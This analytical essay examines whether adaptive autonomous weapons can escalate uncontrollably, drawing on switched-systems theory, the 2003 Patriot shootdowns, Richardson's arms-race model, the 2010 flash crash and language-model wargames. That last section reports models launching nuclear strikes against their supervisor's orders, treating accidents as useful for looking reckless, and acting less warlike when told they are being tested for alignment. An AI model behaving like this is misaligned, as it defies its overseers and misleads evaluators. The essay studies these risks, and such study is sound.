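| 1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 2.6 |

In the first regime, the second unit's drift rises for an hour before it starts to fall. The switch happens at the peak, so the first unit starts learning from a partner whose drift is larger than its own ever was, and neither unit ever has time to recover fully.

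A minimum dwell time prevents this by keeping the system in each regime long enough for the temporary rise to die away. Here about 2.2 hours is enough. If the link changes direction every three hours, the first unit's drift falls from 2 points to 0.7 over six hours. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Hespanha and Morse proved that a few quick switches do not make a linear system unstable if switching is slow enough on average. They also warn that forcing a nonlinear system to stay with the wrong controller for a fixed time can let its state grow to infinity before the next switch.

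If every regime shrinks the drift of a single undelayed threshold, switching between regimes cannot make it unstable, because the drift shrinks whatever order they come in. This also follows from a theorem that Lin and Antsaklis give for systems whose equations can be applied in any order with the same result. The danger requires at least two interacting quantities, or a delay, which makes even a single threshold depend on its earlier values. Switching therefore strengthens the argument mainly for forces with several learning units and unreliable links.

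### Losing and regaining permission to fire

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, described a practical form of the switching problem in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He calls the set of actions an autonomous weapon's software may carry out without fresh human input its permission state. He imagines a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target, whose data link drops and whose view of the target worsens. Its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link comes back for a few seconds. If the rule for restoring permission is simply the reverse of the rule for withdrawing it, the weapon might attack because of one good moment in a long stretch of bad evidence. When the evidence hovers around the limit, the weapon repeatedly gains and loses permission, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". An opponent who could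 disturb the evidence would then have some influence over when the weapon is allowed to fire.

Oktenli's remedy is to withdraw a weapon's permission to act as soon as any required evidence fails, and to restore it slowly. Designers first specify what evidence each kind of action needs. Permission returns only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, a second source has confirmed it, or an operator has approved. The restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it, so it lapses if the target track or the software version changes. Testers attack the rule for restoring permission as well as the recognition model. Oktenli does not propose one waiting time for every weapon, since a short-range defence under heavy attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

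The proposal fits the theory of dwell times. Suppose the link switches between working and failing every ten seconds. A symmetrical rule would change the permission six times a minute, while a rule that requires a minute of good evidence before restoring permission would withhold it until the link settles. Hespanha and Morse proved that a related method, hysteresis, can make switching slow on average. Their supervisor changes controllers only when another looks better by a set margin, so small fluctuations don't trigger a switch.

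Slow restoration would also weaken the drift loop, because a drone that cannot attack produces no strike reports to learn from. But it would not undo existing drift. If the shared threshold has fallen to 84, the twenty drones will still have that threshold when they regain permission. Oktenli's condition that permission should lapse when the policy changes could catch this drift, if the software treated each new threshold as a change that needs approval.

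His article offers an argument but no test results. The nearest measurements come from online retail, where *GATE-DT* (2026) tested a system that removes authority from automated software when its data become untrustworthy. The system withdrew authority within 24 to 61 milliseconds, not counting detection time, and took 56 to 118 seconds to restore it fully after the disruption ended. When several disruptions occurred together, it wrongly held up 4.1% of legitimate transactions, and order completion was 1.9 percentage points lower than under a comparison system. It prevented about 2.2 unsafe actions for each extra legitimate one it held. The study did not vary the waiting time separately, so the results don't establish how much of the benefit came from slow restoration. Delays to retail orders are also a poor guide to the harm caused when an interceptor fails to fire.

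Oktenli considers the objection that an enemy could protect an area by jamming continuously. He replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It could still navigate, observe or return to a safe area. This is a good reply on safety, but it accepts that the weapon will often not attack under jamming, which is when armies most want autonomy. In *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper, Bell (2025) would allow limited autonomous responses without communications under strict conditions programmed in advance, which means the people who write those conditions would decide how much of the protection remains.

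### The Patriot incidents of 2003

All of this assumes that a supervisor who is present and informed will correct the error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that recommends engagements or carries them out itself, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the Tornado's two crew members and the F/A-18's pilot. According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, so these two were 18% of the total. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

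The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification system, which should have answered automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

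The inquiry found a long list of contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used.
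- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
- The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

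The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles over the whole campaign. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the board thought that largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

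Trusting an accurate system can be a mistake when real missiles are rare. The two shootings amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties, but they made up nearly a fifth of the engagements. If a classifier mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and a crew that fired on every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time.

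Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, blamed the human side of the system more than individual operators. Tests had repeatedly shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach crews' training. Over 25 years, upgrades had turned crews from operators into supervisors of an automatic system, while their training still emphasised drills. The army's board of inquiry called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, so their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air had declined.

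In terms of the drift equation, the Patriot crews had a short delay but little corrective authority. They acted in time but confirmed the computer's mistake. The incidents provide no evidence about amplification, since nobody has suggested that the Patriot was changing its own criteria as it fired. The crews also had poor equipment and missing information, so we cannot tell from these incidents how much of the error came from trusting the machine too much.

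### Automation bias and the number of drones

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy deserves. Experiments can distinguish it from the effects of bad equipment, because the experimenter knows the right answer and controls what people see. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an aircraft identification task with help from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most experience. If this holds for soldiers, a short familiarisation course might make supervision worse. But the participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, and they were not in danger.

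Bias and delay interact when one person supervises many drones. Suppose each of n drones sends the supervisor an alert every ten minutes on average, and she takes 20 seconds on average to handle one. If alerts arrive at random and handling times vary as standard queueing theory assumes, the average time from an alert to her decision is 1/(3 − n/10) minutes.

| Drones | Share of her time spent on alerts | Average time to a decision |
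|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 25 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | keeps growing |

Going from 20 drones to 28 adds 40% to the operator's work, but she then takes five times as long to respond to an alert. A commander who saw her coping with 20, with a third of her time free, might easily assign her eight more. She could shorten the delay by cutting the time she spends on each alert to ten seconds, but then she would probably accept more of the software's recommendations without checking them, which would reduce her corrective authority.

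There is therefore no single number of drones that one person can supervise. If amplification is 1 per minute, a decision time of one minute is already at the limit for proportional correction, so even 20 drones are too many. If it is 0.5 per hour, the limit is up to two hours, and the delay from supervising 28 drones is not a problem. These figures come from a formula that treats the average wait as a fixed delay. A trial to settle the matter would have to measure how long the operator took to notice a planted error and how often she corrected it, as well as whether she completed the mission.

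### Whether a human can always abort

A natural objection to the fourth premise is that someone can always call off the attack. If so, supervision need not be continuous or even very good, since one timely order would end the escalation. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, criticises this kind of reassurance in *The End of the Loop*. He argues that saying a human is "in the loop" sets no minimum standard for how much the human contributes to the decision.

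An abort order works only if it reaches the weapon. Neither the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia nor the ten quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly tested had a link to an operator, so nobody could have aborted those attacks after launch. When drones do have a link, it is most likely to fail under jamming, which is also when the drones are most likely to be acting alone.

Someone also has to notice that an abort is necessary. The Patriot crew had a minute in which they could have held fire, but their equipment gave them no reason to. Gradual drift is even harder to notice, because each day's strikes look much like the previous day's and are reported as hits. Even if the link is working and the supervisor is alert, a drone seconds from impact may be too close to its target to divert.

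Lost links, late detection and irreversible attacks tend to occur together. Suppose the link works four times in five, the supervisor notices a wrongful attack in time half the time, and nine attacks in ten are still reversible when she does. If these probabilities were independent, she would stop 36% of wrongful attacks. But jamming that cuts the link may also cut the video she needs to notice the problem, and noticing late makes the attack more likely to be irreversible. Measuring each probability in a separate test would not reveal this dependence.

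The objection is much stronger against concerns about escalation than against concerns about single strikes. The supervisor of the twenty drones can stop the drift without catching a particular attack on a tractor. She can ground the whole force in the evening, or engineers can reject the next day's threshold, and both have hours to do so. When learning takes place between missions, the ability to abort is a strong safeguard as long as somebody checks the threshold.

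For a force that adapts within minutes, designers could have the drones attack only while a supervisor keeps renewing permission, rather than until someone aborts. A lost link would then stop the attack. The supervisor would still have to notice problems, because a person who renews permission every two minutes out of habit provides little more control than a timer.

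## Feedback between opposing forces

So far the twenty drones have had targets but no opponent that responds. The argument's fifth premise is that opponents do respond, and that their response can push the first force to strike more, a kind of feedback that was modeled mathematically long before autonomous weapons existed.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, developed a model of arms races between the two world wars. In it, each country arms faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it already has itself, since arms are expensive and people tire of paying for them. The same equations can describe fighting if u and v are the numbers of strikes that two sides make per day:

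du/dt = r₁v − m₁u + g₁

dv/dt = r₂u − m₂v + g₂

- **r₁ and r₂** are the reaction rates, which measure how strongly each side responds to the other's strikes.
- **m₁ and m₂** are the restraint rates, which measure how strongly a side's own level of effort holds it back, through cost, losses or political unease.
- **g₁ and g₂** are standing grievances, which keep a side striking even if the other stops.

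The levels settle if the product of the restraint rates exceeds the product of the reaction rates. If the restraint product is smaller, a rise on either side leads to further rises on both. Without the grievance terms, these equations have the same form as those for the two drone units that learned from each other's reports.

Suppose both restraint rates are 1 per month and there are no grievances. After a quiet period, side A suddenly makes 10 strikes a day. The table compares reaction rates of 0.8 on both sides with rates of 1.2 on both sides.

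| Months | A's daily strikes, rates 0.8 | B's daily strikes, rates 0.8 | A's daily strikes, rates 1.2 | B's daily strikes, rates 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 17 | 17 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 55 |

If one side reacts at 0.8 and the other at 1.2, the product of their rates is 0.96, and the exchange still dies out but takes almost three years to halve. One side can therefore keep the exchange stable by itself, but against an opponent who reacts at 1.2, it has to keep its own rate below about 0.83.

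Nakonechnyi, Kapustian and Shakotko (2026), in *Forecasting Defense Spending of Conflicting Parties under Uncertainty*, mention versions of the model with delays, which allow for slow defence decisions. A stable pair stays stable when each side reacts late to the other, but it can become unstable when each side's restraint responds late to its own level, for the same reason that late supervision can. With reaction rates of 0.8, this happens once restraint lags by just over a month.

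The same paper applies the model to military budgets. Its coefficients set Ukraine's spending each year at 92% of its previous year's plus 10% of Russia's, and Russia's at 99% of its previous year's plus 60% of Ukraine's. The restraint rates are therefore 0.08 and 0.01, far too small to balance reaction rates of 0.1 and 0.6, so both budgets would eventually grow by about 20% a year indefinitely. Between 2022 and 2025, the actual budgets roughly doubled, Ukraine's from $41 billion to $84 billion and Russia's from $88 billion to $175 billion. But four years of figures are too few to tell whether the countries were reacting to each other's budgets or just paying for the same war.

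### How automation could raise the reaction rates

Speed, the usual worry about automation, doesn't by itself change whether a pair meets Richardson's condition. If automation made all four rates a thousand times faster, both products would grow by the same factor, so the larger one would stay larger. The exchange in the right-hand columns would still be unstable, but it would double every two and a half hours instead of every three and a half months. Automation makes a stable pair unstable only if it speeds up reactions more than it speeds up restraint. This is plausible, because software can order a strike in seconds, while restraint often depends on people counting losses and arguing about them.

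RAND, an American research institute, suggested in a 2020 report on deterrence that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In Richardson's equations, a side that sees fewer enemy strikes cuts its own. If its software notices increases but misses reductions, it will still respond to increases with more strikes, but it won't cut back when the enemy does.

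States can mistake errors for intent. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) describes an autonomous system that malfunctions in a crisis and damages another state's nuclear forces. That state might mistake the accident for the start of a large attack. The paper adds that misidentifying a reconnaissance drone as an armed one could create similar pressure without any damage.

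In a stable pair, the effects of a single accident die out. Accidents do more lasting harm if they change how each side interprets everything else the other does. Suppose a third of all strikes are accidents, and each side reacts at a rate of 1.2 to strikes it considers deliberate but ignores those it accepts as accidental. The effective reaction rate is then two thirds of 1.2, or 0.8, and the pair is stable. If the two sides stop believing each other's explanations, the rate rises to 1.2 and the pair becomes unstable, even though the weapons malfunction no more often.

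Learning could have the same effect. When the enemy moves more vehicles into the area, the twenty drones find more possible targets, and they attack a larger share of them at a threshold of 80 than at 90. A downward drift in the threshold therefore raises the force's reaction rate. Two forces could start well inside the stable range and leave it weeks later without any incident that showed the change.

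Reaction rates might rise for these reasons, but nobody has measured whether they do. Some evidence suggests the opposite, such as the war games mentioned earlier, in which players retaliated more mildly for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

### The idea of a flash war

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on American policy for autonomous weapons, compared this feedback to stock-market crashes. A year later, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer developed the military case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagining two enemy swarms watching each other at close range during a crisis. The two sides could not have tested their control programs together beforehand, and even a glint of sunlight mistaken for a missile launch might start an exchange of fire before a person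 could intervene.

The idea is now a standard part of the debate. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among people's fears about military AI, along with planners relying on recommendations they can't inspect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI create new ways for conflicts to escalate that traditional deterrence may not handle.

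The most detailed recent version is the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. Two of its three authors have worked in finance. The paper extends the worry to forces with a human in the loop, arguing that a commander with minutes to respond to a reported invasion may accept what the software proposes, so human involvement may delay escalation without preventing it. All these versions use the same crash as their precedent, so its details matter.

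### The crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American futures and securities regulators, investigated together. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the crash, and their final report followed at the end of September.

Bad economic news from Europe made markets nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner (Chilton, 2010). At 2.32 pm an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's program fed in orders equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The final report notes that the same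 firm had once taken more than five hours over a sale of this size.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and then began to sell them, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2.45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their net purchases were only about 200. The selling program responded to this volume by selling faster. Because it aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, its own sales would have generated enough volume to keep its selling growing if each contract it sold had changed hands more than about eleven times in the next minute.

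The E-Mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

Trading in individual shares was also severely disrupted. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and some firms withdrew from the market while people checked what was happening. With so few real offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss to close 348 points down.

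The original seller kept selling after the recovery began. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that one firm only sold between 2.32 and 2.51, and according to the final report the program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by the pause. It sold the rest into a rising market. Everyone else responded differently to the selling after the pause, which is good evidence that the crash came from the interaction between the selling and those responses. The timing is consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, but one crash cannot prove it.

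The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency traders the primary drivers of the crash. The regulators did not go that far, and Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit.

### How well the comparison holds

The most obvious difference is that the Chicago exchange could stop buyers and sellers at the same instant, without any trader having to trust another to obey, while war has no equivalent authority. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts this and proposes creating a substitute by treaty. Every autonomous weapon would carry a circuit breaker that paused attacks when a measure of escalation, perhaps based on the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon in use, rose too fast. Sensors would stay on so that commanders could see what was happening. But each army would need to know that the breaker in its enemy's weapons worked, and an aggressor could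 try to take territory without triggering it. The Center acknowledges the second difficulty and suggests a measure that also detects subtler aggression.

Richardson's condition suggests that a shared breaker may not be necessary, because a breaker that one army controls by itself can interrupt the loop. If one side pauses alone, its reaction rate falls to zero, and so does the product of the two sides' rates. The exchange then dies down as long as the other side has some restraint of its own and no large grievance. Commanders will be reluctant to pause alone, however, because of what their army could lose in the meantime.

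When trading firms' computers paused in response to uncertainty, they withdrew their offers and made the crash worse. But a weapon that stops attacking in response to uncertainty reduces the force in use, unless it was defending something. Weapon designers can therefore use automatic pauses more freely than exchanges can, at least for attacks.

Markets also give people a direct financial reason to reverse a crash. When a sound company's shares fall by half in a few minutes, buyers can profit, and their buying brought prices back in 2010. Nobody profits as directly from making peace when fighting becomes excessive. Armies also cannot undo a strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

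The selling program followed a fixed rule throughout the crash, and its sales grew because the market's response fed into that rule, not because the program learned. The crash therefore supports the premise that automated opponents can amplify one another's actions, but it is not evidence about policies that change with experience.

### Language models in command

Most experiments on escalation by AI put language models in the position of national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight simulated nations interacted for 14 turns, each representing a day. The same model controlled all eight nations in each simulation and chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and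 ran ten simulations of each combination of model and starting scenario.

All five models escalated at first. GPT-3.5 escalated the most, and its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario that began without conflict. (The paper calls this a 256% increase, but it is a 156% increase, because 26.02 is 256% of the starting score.) In that scenario, about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training made nuclear attacks 7% of the time. Military capacity rose steadily under every model, as in an arms race.

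These models date from 2023, and every action took effect without delay. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, in 14,400 simulated runs. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some of the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. However, those experiments put a single agent under pressure, with no second force that could respond, so they cannot show feedback between opponents.

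In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied such feedback more directly. Three models released in 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

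| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included signals and threats. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

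Payne also built accidents into the game. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents that replaced less extreme choices, though one of those choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign. Some models treated their own accidents as useful because the accidents might make them look reckless to the opponent.

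A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It put written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time and threatened to use them between 8% and 22% of the time. Payne's figures instead count whole games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance on every turn would produce nuclear use in about 28% of games that long, far below the 64% to 86% that Payne found, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gap. Interaction with an opponent might, but the two studies also used different scenarios and options.

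Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. When they asked each model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. In 24% of cases, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A tendency measured from a few games could therefore be largely due to chance.

Communication and the structure of the game also change the results. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini play a game in which each side repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 81.3% of three-player games and every game where the players knew the number of rounds in advance. Letting the players exchange messages reduced the rate to 42.5%.

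But most of these wars did not build up through mutual escalation. Wars in the basic game broke out after an average of only 0.02 peaceful rounds, so nearly all of them began on the first move, before either player had anything to react to. The game also ended at the first attack, so it measures willingness to strike first, which is a different danger from two sides escalating in response to each other.

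Instructions also have a strong influence. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion, though escalation there included hostile speeches and economic pressure. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a border crisis in which AI players found ways to avoid war twice, once after one side had received new nuclear weapons. In the third version, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson do not claim to know the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and their setup also differed from Payne's in allowing free-form moves. They also found that in Napoleonic games France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had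 happened before, so the model was repeating history rather than reacting to its opponent.

Models also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war. Adding one sentence saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut their average score from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, and all 20 became less willing. The absolute levels in any of these experiments are therefore a poor guide to behaviour in the field, although comparisons within one experiment are more reliable.

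### People commanding automated forces

RAND's 2020 report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, also describes a wargame in which human players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This suggests another way for reactions to strengthen, because each side may delegate more to look determined. But the game was exploratory, and its designers had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so it is better evidence about how people respond to fast machines than about what real machines would do.

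A separate RAND experiment was closer to the scale of individual weapons. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include fully autonomous combat vehicles in fights between companies of soldiers. They studied how well the vehicles would perform but did not examine whether the two sides would escalate.

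No known experiment, including these, tests strike policies that keep learning against each other. The models in Payne's games remember earlier turns and adjust to them, but they act as heads of government choosing from a list of options. A direct test would set two simulated forces like the twenty drones against each other, let both retrain on the results, and record whether the number of strikes settled or kept rising. Until someone does this, the argument that learning forces would drive each other to escalate depends on models such as Richardson's, with reaction rates that nobody has measured.

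### Ammunition, distance and political decisions

Real wars have limits that could keep them from running away as stock prices can. Armies run out of munitions, weapons take time to reach their targets, and governments, not drones, decide whether to go to war. Some of these limits put a ceiling on escalation, while others only slow it down.

Ammunition supply limits how far strikes can escalate. An army that receives 20 warheads a day cannot make more than 20 strikes a day indefinitely, however strongly it reacts, but it can exceed that rate until its stocks run out. With 2,000 warheads in store, it could make 120 strikes a day for 20 days, which may be long enough to do most of the damage it will ever do. An unstable pair also remains unstable under such a limit. Both sides escalate until they reach it and then stay there, much as the two drone units earlier settled at their lowest permitted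 threshold. The limit also applies to only one kind of weapon, and an army that runs short of drones may turn to missiles.

A limit on the number of strikes does not restrict where they land, and a single strike across a border can escalate a war. The relevant limit is range, because a drone that can fly only 40 km cannot spread the fighting 400 km by itself, though the enemy may respond with a longer-range weapon.

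Travel time, by contrast, only slows escalation. Suppose two automated forces have reaction rates of 1.2 per minute and restraint rates of 1 per minute. If each can strike instantly, the exchange doubles about every three and a half minutes. If their drones have to fly 20 km at 100 km/h, each reaction arrives 12 minutes late, and the exchange takes about 50 minutes to double. It still grows without limit, but commanders have more time to notice and ground the drones. Distance gives them no extra time against jamming, cyberattacks or missiles already in the air, and little when two swarms are at close range, the case that worried Altmann and Sauer.

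The argument that leaders decide whether to go to war is strongest before a war starts. In the 2019 crisis over the American surveillance drone, the president decided whether to retaliate and could cancel the strike before it happened. A malfunctioning drone might have caused a similar crisis, but retaliation would still have required his order. So for fast weapons to start a flash war between two countries at peace, the governments would have to let the weapons return fire without human approval, or respond to the first exchange by ordering more attacks.

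Once a war is under way, this protection is weaker. The governments have already authorised the fighting, and delegated weapons can intensify it within that authority. Leaders may also be part of the feedback loop, since public anger over a strike can push them to retaliate. How far they limit escalation depends on when the weapons need their consent. If the drones cannot cross a border or attack a new type of target until a government approves, political control limits how far they can escalate. If the drones may act first and leaders can only call them back, political control is another form of late correction, and it may come too late for a force that reacts within minutes.

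## What structural possibility means and whether it has been shown

Ruhangariyo concludes that escalation instability becomes "structurally possible" when amplification exceeds correction. A reader could take that phrase in three ways, and each needs different evidence:

- The model claim is that a mathematical model of a learning force escalates without limit at some settings. A single worked example proves it.
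- The design claim is that a real force will escalate unless someone designs it not to. To prove this, researchers would have to measure amplification and correction in several forces that engineers had built by ordinary methods, and find that amplification was usually larger.
- The forecast is that forces in the field are likely to escalate. This would take a record of how many forces learn from their own strikes, how long they have operated and how often their drift has run away.

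The model claim is true, because drift in the linear equation grows without limit when a is 0.5 and c is 0.4. But it is a weak claim, because almost any model in which a quantity feeds its own growth has settings like these. A microphone in the same room as its loudspeaker will howl if someone turns the volume up far enough, but most concerts avoid this because a technician has set the volume beforehand.

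### From the model to a real force

The five premises fare differently against the evidence.

1. Policies adapt. This is true between missions, since engineers have retrained combat software overnight. No public evidence shows a strike weapon learning in flight.
2. Adaptation can amplify itself. Researchers have proved this for models of repeated retraining, but nobody has shown that strike results feed back into any fielded weapon's readiness to fire.
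3. Local limits do not guarantee joint stability. This is true in general, although a limit on the drifting quantity itself, such as a fixed floor for the threshold, does cap the drift of the whole force.
4. Supervision is late or intermittent. This has the best evidence of the five, because some drones have flown with no link at all. How much it matters depends on how fast the force learns.
5. Opponents react. They plainly do, but war games disagree about whether their reactions add to escalation.

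Even if all five are true, they do not establish the design claim, because two of them concern only what can happen or what local limits do not guarantee. Ruhangariyo connects the mathematics to real forces by stating in the abstract that autonomous strike systems "increasingly incorporate adaptive policy updates" and reinforcement. If that is right, real forces contain the parts that could make them unstable. The design claim also requires that amplification exceed correction in forces as armies normally build and supervise them.

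This extra premise has some support. An army that fields a learning weapon wants it to learn, one supervisor costs less than five, and hits are easier to record than wrongful strikes. But armies also have reasons to limit drift, even if they have never thought about escalation. A drone that attacks tractors wastes warheads, and it may attack friendly vehicles too. Engineers who care only about winning would still want to compare each new version with the last, which might keep correction ahead of amplification. No army has published the two rates for any weapon, so the design claim remains open.

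The forecast is further from proof. No public record describes a force that became more likely to fire by learning from its own strikes, but a short record without such a case would not be very reassuring. If a force had a 1% chance of runaway escalation on any given day, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 days without it. Three hundred quiet days, counting only those on which the force was learning, would therefore be fairly good evidence that the daily risk was below 1%. But a force with a daily risk of 0.1% would usually get through them too.

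### Estimating the two rates

Engineers first need a way to measure drift. This is easy for a single threshold. For a network with millions of parameters, they could keep a fixed set of test images and count those on which a new version would fire but the authorised version would not. If there were 30 such images out of 1,000, the drift would be 3%.

The drift score may not hold in settings that the test images don't cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The paper also warns that repeatedly tuning a system for one setting can overfit it to that setting. A new version could then show zero drift on the test images and still fire far more readily somewhere else.

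Engineers could estimate amplification by running a trial with mock targets and no live weapons. They would set the twenty drones' threshold to 88 instead of 90, let the learning program process a day's reports, and see how far it moved the threshold. They would do this once with the supervisor's corrections switched off, to measure amplification alone, and once with them on, to measure what remains after correction. The difference between the two results is the corrective authority.

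Archived flights cannot replace the trial. Drones with a threshold of 90 never attack objects that score 88 or 89, so the archive contains no strike reports on those objects. The trial must also reproduce the mistakes in real reports. If the testers correctly record every mock tractor as a tractor, they remove the error that made the program lower its threshold, and their estimate of amplification will be too low.

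Random variation makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose the drift, after correction, grows by 10% a day, and chance typically moves the threshold by 1 point a day. If the drift starts at 2 points, the expected change after a day is 0.2 points, which is too small to detect in a single trial. Over about a hundred trials, the expected change would be twice the typical error of the average. Starting from a drift of 10 points would give the same ratio in only four trials, but those trials would test the program at a threshold of 80, where it may behave quite differently.

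Corrective authority is harder to determine because a person holds much of it. A supervisor who knows she is in a trial is probably more alert than she would be in the third month of a campaign. An exercise also leaves out the enemy, whose reactions could change amplification as soon as real fighting began.

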